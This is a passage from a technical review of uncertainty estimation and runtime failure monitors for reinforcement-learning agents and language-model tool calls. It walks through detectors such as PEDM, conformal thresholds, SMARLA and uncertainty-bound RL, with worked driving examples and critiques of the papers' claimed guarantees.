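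On Swimmer, ensemble members trained separately, each only on its own steps, had an average return of 171 when acting alone, close to plain PPO's 179. Averaging the actions of four of them reduced the return to 0.4, presumably because each had learned a different way of swimming. The critics were also poor detectors, with AUROCs between 0.16 and 0.34 in four tasks. Each critic estimates the return of its own policy, so the critics' estimates can differ in a familiar state even when all are accurate. The value networks in Hoel's ensembles avoid this problem because they all estimate the value of the same best policy.

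Researchers have since shown little interest in action probabilities for control tasks; none of the eight detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench* uses them. Language model research relies on them much more.

### Tool calls by language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which means writing a command, such as a web search or a bank transfer, for another program to run. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, June 2026) trains a model to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user for missing information and admitting that it can't help. Its uncertainty score is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so complete certainty gives 1. Before training, the perplexities of right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5%. Ordinary reward training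 raised the overlap to 70.2%, because the model became confident in its wrong decisions too. (The paper's introduction describes these two figures as the share of wrong decisions with low uncertainty, which is a different quantity.) The paper's method, TRUST, multiplies the reward for choosing the right action by a factor that rises with the average perplexity of wrong responses minus that of right ones. If wrong responses average 1.3 and right ones 1.1, the factor is 0.88; if there is no gap, it is 0.5. With TRUST, the overlap was 35.3%. Accuracy was 69.4% before training, 72.5% after ordinary training and 80.8% with TRUST.

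Zhou and colleagues used the score only to improve training, but others have tested it as a flag. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, found that the summed log-probability of a call's tokens separated right from wrong calls with an average AUROC of 0.76 over eight models. Counting only the tokens that affect the call's meaning raised this to 0.78, and withholding the 30% of calls that this version rated most uncertain increased accuracy from 79% to 86% on one of the harder sets of requests. Such scores can still miss mistakes that the model makes confidently. Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *T-Lens*, describe a model that was asked for the area of a triangle and used the only tool it had, a body-mass-index calculator, entering the triangle's height as a person's height. At a threshold that blocked 5% of necessary calls,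 token entropy stopped 35% of such inappropriate calls. Adding two signals from the network's internal state, one of which indicates whether the tool fits the request, raised this to 52%.

Tool calls differ from control tasks in several ways. Testers can usually mark each call as right or wrong, whereas the PPO tests only labelled states as familiar or unfamiliar. A call also consists of many tokens, few of which determine the decision. If 39 tokens are certain and one is a coin toss, the perplexity is only 1.02, so averaging hides the uncertain token. Token probabilities also cover only the current call, while a Q-value covers everything that follows. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that accurate confidence at each step does not determine the chance that a whole task succeeds. For example, when each of ten steps is right 90% of the time,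 all ten are right in 35% of runs if the errors are independent, but in 90% if they always occur in the same runs. In the paper's tests of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict errors better than the step number alone.

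## Errors of a transition model, and direct prediction of failure

Ensemble disagreement, return distributions and action probabilities all come from the agent's own estimates. A monitor can instead learn a transition model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and raise an alarm when the actual next state is too far from the prediction. Such a monitor works with any agent because it needs only a record of states and actions. Danesh and Fern (2021) presented an early version in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, using a recurrent network that predicts each observation from the previous ones.

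### The probabilistic ensemble detector

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which later studies use as a baseline. They ran a trained agent for 50 episodes in its normal environment and recorded every state, action and next state. They used 90% of this data to train five networks, each on its own bootstrap sample. For every number in the next state, such as a position or a speed, each network outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve of likely values. The variance accounts for chance, while differences between the five networks' predictions reflect epistemic uncertainty.

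In operation, the detector draws 200 samples from each network's prediction, which gives 1,000 guesses at the next state. The agent then acts, and the detector compares every guess with what happened:

error of a guess = average of (guessed value − actual value)² over all the numbers in the state

score = smallest error among the 1,000 guesses

Suppose the truck brakes from 10 metres per second, and a small detector with three networks draws two guesses from each for the speed one second later: 6.9, 7.1, 7.0, 7.3, 6.8 and 7.0. On a dry road the actual speed is 7.05. The closest guesses are 0.05 away, so the score is 0.05², or 0.0025. On ice the truck is still moving at 9.0. The closest guess is 7.3, so the score is 1.7², or 2.89. A threshold of 0.04 would flag the ice but not the dry road.

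Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, median and largest error, but the smallest error worked best in all their scenarios. One good guess is enough to show that the outcome was within the normal range. For example, if an approaching car turns off half the time, the guesses should cover both possibilities, so some will be close to whichever one occurs. But using the smallest error can also miss anomalies, because widely scattered guesses come close to almost any outcome.

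The detector therefore needs networks that predict the right amount of spread. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) point out that deep networks are often poorly calibrated. They corrected the predicted probabilities with a small second model fitted to separate data, which improved the plans agents made with the transition model.

### Before the step or after it

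The variance of the guesses can be computed before the truck brakes, but the prediction error only afterwards. In the example, the variance is about 0.025 on both surfaces because the state doesn't include the grip of the road. Each network receives the same input and makes the same guess on both surfaces, and adding more networks wouldn't change this.

In 2023, Haider and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated robots after changing body masses, distorting the agent's actions or pushing the robots. The variance had AUROCs of 0.49, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.48, while the smallest error had 0.96, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.89. They suggest that the variance did worse because the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in abnormal states. Another possible reason, as in the ice example, is that a push or a heavier arm may not show in the input until the robot has moved.

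*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports a smaller gap, with prediction error averaging 0.917 and disagreement 0.864 across six environments. Three of the four anomalies behind these averages corrupt the observations, for example by adding sensor noise. The input is therefore unusual before the agent acts, which can make the networks' predictions disagree.

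Disagreement has a practical advantage, though, because an agent can compute it for every available action and reject the doubtful ones, but can compute a prediction error only for an action it has already taken. At 15 metres per second, with one decision per second, the truck travels 15 metres before the first error is available, and then needs another 37.5 metres to stop. If an anomaly begins less than 52.5 metres from the line, the first alarm comes too late for the truck to stop in time.

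### Surprise is not danger

A prediction error shows that the environment has responded unexpectedly, which may or may not affect the agent's performance. When Haider and colleagues changed the robots' physics by only 1%, PEDM detected the change little better than guessing, but the agents' returns hardly changed, so the missed detections did little harm. In a cart-and-pole task, PEDM detected large disturbances with an AUROC of 0.96, but these reduced the return by only 2%, so most of the flags would have interrupted an agent that was performing well.

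The opposite case is more dangerous. Mittag and colleagues describe unfamiliar situations that no transition model can detect, because each step remains perfectly predictable. The fast car at the junction could be such a case. A transition model trained on slow traffic may well have learned that a car's next position is its current position plus its speed. This rule also holds at 23 metres per second, so the error stays small while the truck pulls out in front of the car.

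A large error can also mean only that the next state was hard to predict. Mittag and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding a second network that predicts the previous state from the next one, and used the difference between the two networks' errors as the score. A control without the backward network separated normal from abnormal steps about as well and warned sooner, so they recommend the simpler version. It compares each error with the usual error at the same moment of an episode, then averages the result over the last 20 steps. Most of the improvement came from the averaging. Comparing errors by moment works when every episode unfolds in roughly the same way, which is not the case in traffic.

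Haider and colleagues limited their work to tasks in which the agent observes the full state. A driver never observes the full state, but Gardille and Ahmad's *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* still proposes this kind of detection for driving, because even slight differences in how states follow one another can make a trained agent behave unexpectedly.

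### What conformal prediction promises

Each of these scores needs a threshold. Haider and colleagues had no abnormal data to tune one on, so they tried the highest score in five normal validation episodes. This worked reasonably well in three tasks. In the fourth, a running robot, it missed many anomalies, and using the mean score as a lower threshold worked better. The robot's episodes lasted 1,000 steps instead of 150 or 200, so the validation data contained a larger number of rare peaks.

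Conformal prediction replaces such rules of thumb with a threshold that has a known false-alarm rate. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) describes the standard version. Suppose a detector scores 99 normal steps that it did not train on, and the designer sets the threshold at the 95th smallest score. If the next step is also normal, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds for any score and any network, even poor ones.

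The same reasoning explains what happened to the running robot. With n normal scores, the chance that the next one exceeds all of them is 1 in n + 1. Five episodes of 200 steps therefore give a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and five episodes of 1,000 steps give 0.02%, so the same rule allowed one-fifth as many false alarms with the longer episodes. For a truck that makes one decision a second, limiting false alarms to one per hour would require at least 3,599 calibration scores.

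The guarantee covers only false alarms. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) states its guarantees for errors on normal data, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) adds that how well the method catches outliers depends on the choice of score. A random score would also satisfy the guarantee, but with a 5% limit on false alarms it would flag only 5% of abnormal steps, the same share as normal ones.

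### Why successive steps are a problem

The ranking argument assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Scores from a single drive are not exchangeable, because scores close together in time tend to be similar. If the truck spends half a minute behind a swerving cyclist, the detector records 30 high scores in a row, which contain much less information than 30 scores from separate drives. The next score will probably also be high, even if high scores are rare on an average day.

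How much this matters depends on the process's mixing time t, which is roughly the number of steps until the starting state no longer affects where the process is. In *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, Zheng and Proutiere (2024) prove that with n calibration steps, the actual coverage differs from the promised coverage by at most the order of √(t ln n / n). For a mixing time of 100 and 10,000 calibration steps, this is 0.30 before constant factors, which would make a promised false-alarm rate of 5% nearly meaningless. Keeping only every Kth calibration step, for a suitable K, reduces the bound to the order of t / (n ln n), or about 0.001 in this example.

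Barber and Pananjady found that the standard method usually does much better than the older bound suggests. In their simulations, the loss of coverage was roughly proportional to t/n, which is 0.01 in the example, and they prove a bound that explains this pattern. Dependence also makes the false-alarm rate in any one test less predictable. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, calculate how much the rate should vary, so a tester who sees 8% instead of the target 5% can judge whether the difference is due to chance or a fault.

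Long calibration runs can therefore make up for much of the dependence between steps, but not for a change in the environment. If traffic becomes denser after calibration, prediction errors may grow everywhere, raising the false-alarm rate.

### A guarantee of detection?

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) claim a stronger result, a guaranteed rate of detecting abnormal steps. Their detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state into a short code and rebuild it from that code, with the previous state as context. They rebuild a next state accurately if similar states often followed that previous state in training, so a large rebuilding error indicates a rare or impossible transition.

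For calibration, the program runs the agent for M more steps in the training environment and sorts the resulting 5M errors from smallest to largest. The designer chooses δ, and the threshold is the error at position δ × 5M in the list. The detector flags a step only if all five networks' errors reach the threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

But the calibration list contains only normal steps, so it can't be used to estimate how often the detector will catch abnormal ones. Suppose δ is 0.05, which is meant to guarantee a 95% detection rate. Each network's error then reaches the threshold on about 95% of normal steps. Abnormal steps will reach it at least as often if their errors tend to be larger, but only because the detector flags almost everything. Requiring all five networks to agree lowers the share of flagged normal steps to 77% if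 their errors are independent, but it can also lower the detection rate, so 95% is no longer guaranteed. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms. With δ at 0.95, the rule becomes ordinary conformal prediction for each network, with a false-alarm rate of about 5% and no guarantee about detection.

The calibration steps are also consecutive, taken from a continuing run, and each adds five errors for the same transition. A list of 5,000 errors may therefore represent only a few hundred independent situations, or fewer.

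The experiments report AUROCs, which don't depend on δ, so they don't test the guarantee, but they do support the score. In four simulated tasks with altered physics or randomly disturbed actions, the method reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. It also detected rarely visited states in the unaltered environment, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.94. The value-based detector UBOOD did about as well at this in three of the tasks, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85.

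Prashant and colleagues label a step as normal if the transition is ordinary but its value is uncertain because of an unfamiliar transition further ahead. This label is right for testing transitions, but it means that the early warning a value ensemble can give counts as a false alarm.

### SMARLA

The monitor in *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) predicts whether the current episode will end in a safety violation, rather than detecting whether a situation is unusual. It learns from recorded episodes, some of which ended in a violation.

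The monitor uses only the agent's Q-values. It divides each one by a fixed number d, rounds up, and groups states with the same list of results into one abstract state. Suppose d is 2 and the truck's network gives "go", "cruise" and "stop" Q-values of 6.5, 6.1 and 5.4. These become 4, 4 and 3. Another state with Q-values of 7.2, 6.3 and 5.9 gives the same list, so both belong to the same abstract state. In a highway driving task, this method reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 abstract ones.

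Each episode then becomes a row of ones and zeros that shows which abstract states the agent has visited so far, but not in what order. The program trains a random forest on these rows and the known outcomes. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the episodes. The monitor averages the trees' predictions to estimate the probability of a violation, and updates this estimate after every step.

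An alarm sounds when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around this average exceeds 50%. The interval is calculated from the spread of the trees' predictions divided by the square root of the number of trees. Adding trees therefore narrows the interval without adding evidence about the road, so it works better as an adjustable margin than as a literal 95% confidence interval.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on 1,000 new episodes in each of three tasks. In the first, a cart balancing a pole must not leave its track. In the second, a car in a valley must not roll over the left edge, and in the third, a car on a three-lane highway must not hit another vehicle.

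| Task | Training episodes | Unsafe ones among them | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average share of the episode left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 2,200 | 215 | 99 of 99 | 11 | 71% |
| Car in a valley | 2,200 | 279 | 132 of 132 | 2 | 77% |
| Highway | 4,000 | 222 | 40 of 59 | 46 | 45% |

The results for the first two tasks are impressive, but both involve a single object that builds up momentum towards a fixed edge. The highway task is closer to real driving, and SMARLA missed a third of the collisions in it and raised more false alarms than correct warnings. The paper's precision of about 96% obscures these errors because it is a weighted average dominated by the many safe episodes. Highway warnings came about three steps before the collision on average, and sometimes only one. The figures may also be slightly optimistic, since Zolfagharian and colleagues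 chose d partly by how well the monitor performed in operation.

### The price of learning from failures

SMARLA needed more than 200 violations per task for training. These are easy to collect in a simulator with a mediocre agent, but if an agent crashes once in 1,000 episodes, collecting 200 crashes takes about 200,000 episodes. The monitor therefore becomes harder to train as the agent improves. Retraining the agent also changes its Q-values, so the monitor then needs new examples.

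SMARLA can also predict only the kinds of failure in its records. When the agent reaches an abstract state that never occurred in training, SMARLA ignores that state and relies on the rest of the episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent instead, but found that such states were few and that the predictions were still correct without them. However, they tested SMARLA in the same environments used for training, where unfamiliar situations are likely to be rare. An unfamiliar situation also may not produce a new abstract state. If the network gives "go" as high a Q-value for a car at 23 metres per second as for a slow one, the monitor receives the Q-values of a safe crossing.

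### Three monitors compared

| | PEDM | Transition estimation with a conformal threshold | SMARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data it needs | Normal episodes | Normal episodes, with some kept for calibration | Episodes with known outcomes, including many failures |
| Access to the agent | States and actions | States visited under a fixed policy | Q-values for a small set of actions |
| Earliest warning | One step after the environment responds abnormally | One step after a rare or abnormal transition | Before the failure, once the episode resembles earlier unsafe ones |
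| Meaning of "unreliable" | Unfamiliar situation | Unfamiliar situation | Coming failure |

Both transition detectors can respond to a fault that nobody anticipated, but they can't predict whether it will cause harm. SMARLA is trained to predict harm, so it can avoid flagging an unusual event that is harmless. It can also keep its alarm on once a crash is certain, even though the variance of returns has fallen to zero.

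In their usual settings, none of the three methods would flag a gamble at the half-hidden junction. The transitions are normal until a car appears, and even a perfect estimate of the crash risk, 10.8%, is far below SMARLA's 50% threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10% would flag every approach to the junction, including the nine in ten that end without a crash. The three methods would also miss an agent that stops for no reason on an empty road, because the truck slows down exactly as predicted and no violation follows.

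## What happens after a flag

An uncertainty score affects what the agent does only when it crosses a threshold and triggers a response. The threshold and response have to be chosen together, because a false flag that slows a truck slightly is much less disruptive than one that ends its trip.

### Setting the threshold

Designers usually set the threshold a little above the scores seen in familiar conditions, as Hoel and colleagues did for their intersection agent in 2020. The margin matters because a driving agent makes many decisions. At 10 a second, it makes 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 360 false flags, or one every ten seconds. If that hour includes one real danger and the detector catches it, 360 of the 361 flags are false.

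High scores tend to come in runs, so passengers would notice fewer interruptions than there are flags. The 360 flags might amount to 18 interruptions of two seconds each, but that would still mean braking for no visible reason about every three minutes.

Uncertainty scores recorded with the flag switched off, as in Hoel and colleagues' highway study, can also be misleading. Once a fallback can intervene, the vehicle gets into situations that the agent rarely causes by itself, such as driving slowly on a fast road after hard braking. Scores may be higher in these situations and trigger more flags. A second calibration with the flag switched on would show whether this happens.

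A designer can also limit false alarms per trip instead of per decision. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, takes the highest smoothed score from each normal run and sets the threshold from these maxima. A designer with 19 normal drives could set the threshold at the largest of their 19 maxima. The chance that the next normal drive contains any false flags is then at most 5%, by the same ranking argument that conformal prediction applies to single steps. For hour-long drives with 10 independent decisions a second, a 5% chance per drive corresponds to about 1.4 false alarms per million decisions.

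*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes this kind of threshold as simple but conservative, since a single peak anywhere in a run can raise it for the whole run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during a run, which suits a robot repeating a task better than a truck in traffic. The method's false-alarm guarantee holds only approximately on new tasks, because the calibration runs come from familiar tasks.

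None of these thresholds limits the number of missed dangers. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that these often do more harm than false alarms. Limiting missed dangers requires examples of danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates on runs in which a robot spilled a bottle. With 19 recorded spills, the threshold could be the lowest of the failure scores that preceded them. A new spill of the same kind would then trigger the fallback at least 95% of the time. This detection guarantee is sound, unlike one based only on normal data, but it doesn't limit false alarms.

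*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) requires a threshold to meet both limits at once, and sets none if no threshold passes both tests on recorded runs. Passing takes a lot of data. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 10% of failures, a designer needs at least 29 recorded failures, and the monitor must catch them all. A monitor that misses 10% of failures would still catch 29 in a row 4.7% of the time.

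### Rejecting an action or replacing the decision

Hoel's 2020 systems reject individual actions, so when the truck met the speeding car on the highway, it lost only the option of changing lanes and braked gently, at 1 metre per second squared. In the 2021 system, the fallback replaces the whole decision if the action with the highest mean value fails the uncertainty check. On the highway, that rule would have made the truck brake at 4 metres per second squared with traffic behind it.

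However, rejecting individual actions for high uncertainty can leave the agent with only a terrible one, because the networks may agree that it is terrible. Suppose "go" has a mean value of 7 and a standard deviation of 3, "stop" has 5 and 2.5, and "cruise" has −9 and 0.5. A limit of 2 on the standard deviation rejects "go" and "stop" and leaves "cruise", which would almost certainly cause a collision. To prevent this, the designer could also require a minimum mean value and use the fallback when no action meets both conditions.

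Both rules treat a score just below the threshold completely differently from one just above it, although the spread of ten networks is only a rough estimate. Hoel and colleagues therefore suggested passing a graded confidence to a separate safety layer:

confidence = 1 − (score − minimum score) / (threshold − minimum score)

The highway threshold was 0.02. If the minimum is 0.01, the usual score in ordinary traffic, then braking gently in the lane, with a score of 0.015, has a confidence of 0.5. Changing lanes in front of the speeding car, with a score of 0.025, has a confidence of −0.5. The safety layer could keep a larger distance as confidence falls and forbid any action whose confidence is below zero. The highway experiments did not include this. The closest tested design is the safety filter of Li and colleagues, which also responds gradually to uncertainty. In either case, someone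 has to decide how much extra distance to keep at a confidence of 0.5, since the number is not a probability.

### Fallbacks that fail

Stopping is safe only in some places, so the 2021 fallback leaves the agent in control once the truck can no longer stop before the junction. If the truck is at full speed, a flag in the last 37.5 metres before the junction therefore has no effect, even though mistakes are most dangerous there.

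Harder braking shortens this unprotected stretch. In the 2020 intersection study, the agent could brake at up to 5 metres per second squared and the fallback at up to 10, so from 10 metres per second the fallback needed 5 metres to stop instead of 10. But 10 metres per second squared is about the most that good tyres allow on dry asphalt, so this fallback would not work as designed on a wet road.

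A fallback can also keep the vehicle safe without getting it to its destination. Waiting works when one car is speeding, because the car passes, but not when all the traffic is fast, as the timeouts in the 2021 tests showed. The flag stays on as long as its cause lasts, so the vehicle needs a fallback that can finish the trip.

One option is to learn such a fallback in advance. In *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* (2022), Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues trained two agents to turn left across a line of oncoming cars. One learned the fastest solution, accelerating to turn before the first car. The other lost reward for driving at similar speeds to the first agent, and learned to slow down and turn between two cars. The researchers then enlarged the first car's collision zone by 50% to represent uncertainty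 about its position. Accelerating now led to a collision, while the slower turn remained safe. The result might have been reversed if the second car's position had been uncertain instead, so the fallback has to suit the cause of the flag. Lecerf and colleagues left switching between the two agents to later work.

Some fallbacks are irreversible. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) studied a simulated six-rotor drone that must stay inside a permitted box of airspace. Its fallback turns off the rotors and opens a parachute, which ends the mission. They used reinforcement learning to train the switch that triggers this fallback, with a reward of −1 for leaving the box and −α for opening the parachute. If this is the last chance to act and the parachute always works, opening it gives the higher expected reward when the chance of leaving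 the box exceeds α, or 20% if α = 0.2. If there is still time, it can be better to wait. The threshold therefore depends on the penalties for the two mistakes, unlike a threshold set at a percentile of the scores from familiar situations.

The irreversible parachute also made training difficult. If the switch tries a random deployment in 1% of steps, a flight of 500 steps has a 99% chance of ending under the parachute, so training includes almost no completed missions. False alarms in operation would also end flights early. Lazarus and colleagues instead began training with flights in which a simple rule opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge. The random winds pushed an unprotected drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights. For a given rate of deployments, the learned switch kept the drone inside more often than the distance rule did. However, the simulated parachute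 affected only vertical motion, whereas a real one could drift over the boundary in the wind.

### Uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning

A baseline policy avoids some of these problems because it can drive the whole route. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) presents uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning (UBRL), which uses the learned policy only where it seems likely to do better than such a baseline. UBRL covers uncertainty from limited data and poor fitting, but not uncertainty about other drivers' intentions.

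The baseline is a rule-based planner. Ten times a second, it generates seven possible paths for the next six seconds, each with its own speeds. It predicts the movements of nearby vehicles with a simple model, such as constant speed in a straight line, and discards every path that would lead to a collision. It then takes the remaining path that best balances comfort and progress, or brakes if none remains. The learned policy chooses from the same seven paths and a braking path.

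Ten value networks, trained on overlapping samples of the data, estimate the value of each path. Each network votes for every path that it rates above the baseline's choice, and the path with the most votes becomes the learned action. UBRL takes it only if three conditions hold:

- its average value over the ten networks is at least that of the baseline's action
- its share of the votes exceeds a threshold
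- a counter shows that training has used both actions often enough in similar states

If any condition fails, the baseline drives. For example, suppose the baseline wants to brake and the learned action is to go:

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
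| Brake | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Seven of the ten networks rate going above braking, and going also has the higher mean rating. With a vote threshold of 0.5, a minimum count of 40, and counts of 60 for going and 200 for braking, the car goes. If the count for going were 12, the car would brake. It would also brake if the last three networks rated going at only 0.50, because the mean for going would fall to about 0.75, even though the vote would still be seven to three.

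When the networks disagree about the situation but agree on the best action, a limit on the spread can raise a needless flag. Voting avoids this because the vote is unanimous.

Zhou and colleagues treat the share of votes as the probability that the learned action is better, but ten votes are weak evidence. If each network guessed at random, an action would get seven or more votes 17% of the time. The agent also chooses the most popular of seven alternatives to the baseline's action. If all the guesses were independent, at least one alternative would get seven or more votes 73% of the time. Real votes are correlated, so the 73% figure exaggerates the problem, but choosing the most popular action still favours actions that got extra votes by chance, just as choosing the highest Q-value favours overestimates.

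The counter protects against a different error, where all the networks agree but are wrong. It divides the range of every input into ten intervals and counts how often training has used each action in each resulting cell. A car much faster than any in training should fall in an empty cell, whatever the networks predict. But four vehicles with four numbers each would give 10¹⁶ cells, so a new but harmless combination of positions can easily have a count of zero. The count also includes repeated training on the same stored step, so a high count doesn't always mean varied experience.

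### One deviation at a time

In ordinary Q-learning, the target assumes that the agent will take the highest-rated action in the next state. Zhou and colleagues assume instead that the baseline will choose the next action:

target = reward + γ × (value of the baseline's action in the next state)

The learned value therefore estimates only the return if the car deviates from the baseline once and then lets the baseline drive. This suits a system that may hand control back at any moment. By the policy improvement theorem, if an agent deviates only where the true value of deviating once is at least as high as the baseline's, it does at least as well as the baseline from every state, even if it deviates many times.

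The drawback is that some good plans need several deviations in a row. Accelerating through a gap may work if the car keeps accelerating, but may be worse than waiting if the baseline brakes a tenth of a second later. The first step of a good plan can therefore get a lower value than waiting. A single deviation of a tenth of a second also changes the outcome very little, so the networks have to detect small differences between actions.

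### The left-turn experiment

The test was a left turn at a simulated T-junction without traffic lights, where the other vehicles reacted to the agent's car with some randomness. Zhou and colleagues saved the agent at different stages of training and gave each version 1,000 attempts. An attempt failed if the car collided or stood still for about five seconds.

UBRL's success rate rose from 67.2% early in training to 94.8% after more than 300,000 steps. An ordinary learned policy without the baseline did worse than the baseline until about 120,000 steps and levelled off at about 200,000 steps. The baseline was therefore most useful early in training, when the learned policy alone would have been dangerous.

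Raising the vote threshold above 0.4 made the fully trained system worse, because the baseline replaced good learned actions more often. At a threshold of 1, the baseline always drove. Below 0.4, the threshold made little difference, probably because the other conditions were already blocking the doubtful actions. Success was lower without the counter and improved as the minimum count rose, but it could fall again above about 80. The evidence for the simple counter is therefore better than the evidence for a strict vote, at least once training is complete. A strict vote might still help earlier in training, but the study tested the vote threshold only on the fully trained system.

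The success rate also doesn't distinguish between stationary cars and collisions, which are very different failures. The early rate corresponds to 328 failures in 1,000 attempts and the final rate to 52. If 310 of the early failures were stationary cars and all 52 of the final ones were collisions, collisions would have almost tripled, from 18 to 52. There is no sign that this happened, but Zhou and colleagues don't report the two kinds of failure separately.

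The car also gets the same reward, 0, for a collision and for getting stuck. It gets 1 for completing the turn. With a discount factor of 0.995 and ten steps a second, a two-second delay reduces that reward by about 10%. An immediate turn with a 9% risk of collision therefore has a higher value than a turn with no risk two seconds later.

### Three example cases

To show that the networks recognise unfamiliar situations, Zhou and colleagues picked three cases from the ends of episodes, where the true value is simply the final reward:

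| Case | Training count | Variance of the ten estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 431 | 0.005 |
| Rare | 38 | 0.013 |
| Never seen | 0 | 0.017 |

The variance is higher where the count is lower, as intended. But there are only three cases, and with ten networks the difference between variances of 0.013 and 0.017 could easily be chance. The standard deviations are 0.07, 0.11 and 0.13, so even the unseen case has less than twice the spread of the familiar one.

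The estimates were close to the true value in all three cases, including the one the agent had never seen. The higher variance therefore indicated unfamiliarity but not a large error. Handing over to the baseline in such a case may replace a good decision with a worse one. The three cases were unusually easy because they came at the end of an episode, where the network doesn't have to predict any later decisions.

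In another example, the learned policy starts the turn with a variance of 0.007. After 0.2 seconds it chooses to accelerate, but the variance has risen to 0.028 and the training count is zero. The baseline brakes almost to a standstill, and the learned policy completes the turn after 0.6 seconds. Zhou and colleagues credit the uncertainty estimate with avoiding a possible collision. However, variance is not one of the three conditions for using the learned action, and the zero count would have been enough to block that action. Zhou and colleagues also don't report what happened when the car was allowed to accelerate.

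### How much the guarantee covers

The paper states that UBRL "guarantees to outperform baseline policy", even with a poorly trained agent, and defines this as doing at least as well in every state. The policy improvement theorem would support this guarantee if the values were exact, but UBRL uses estimates. With a vote threshold of 0.5, it can accept an action even when four of its ten networks estimate a lower value for it than for the baseline's action. A guarantee would need a limit on the networks' errors.

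The experiment supports the weaker claim that UBRL did better on average at one junction, in the kind of traffic it had trained on. With 1,000 attempts, a success rate near 67% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the test could miss a small disadvantage early in training. The learned action could also be worse in some states even if it is better on average.

Even a perfect guarantee would only be relative to the baseline. Early in training, when the baseline presumably did most of the driving, about a third of attempts failed. The baseline predicts that other cars will keep a constant speed, so it should handle a car approaching at a steady 23 metres per second, which was too fast for Hoel's agent, but not one that suddenly turns across its path. UBRL has no separate check for situations where neither policy is reliable.

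### Asking an expert

A flag can also call for help. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent ask an expert for an action whenever the variance of its return exceeds a threshold. Their method, HULA, needs no ensemble or set of quantiles. It trains one network to estimate the mean return Q and another to estimate M, the mean of the squared return. The variance is M − Q². The target for M comes from squaring the reward plus the discounted later return:

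target for M = r² + 2γr × (next Q) + γ² × (next M)

The paper prints the middle term without the factor r. Suppose the next state leads to a return of 10 or 0 with equal probability, so its Q is 5 and its M is 50. With a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9, the current state has an M of 1 − 9 + 40.5 = 32.5 and a Q of 3.5. The variance is 32.5 − 3.5² = 20.25.

Singi and colleagues tested HULA on small grid maps and compared it with agents that learn when to call the expert by being penalized for each call. Each of these agents made about 70,000 calls during training on the fully visible maps, while HULA made none. On a map with traps, where the agent often slipped in a random direction, HULA and the penalized agents did about equally well for the same number of calls. On a map where the agent could see only the 5-by-5 patch around itself, HULA did better when it could make more than two and up to eight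 calls.

The rival did better than HULA on a map with a risky shortcut. It had learned to head for the shortcut because help would be available there, whereas HULA had trained without help and learned to avoid it. HULA also identified only one of the five states with the highest true variance on that map, compared with four of five on each of the other maps.

The expert in these tests was unusually powerful. Its moves never slipped on the slippery maps, and it could see all of the partly visible map. Asking the expert therefore removed the randomness or missing information that caused the variance. At the half-hidden junction, a remote operator with the same camera images could see no more behind the obstacle than the agent could, so calling the operator would not reduce the high variance.

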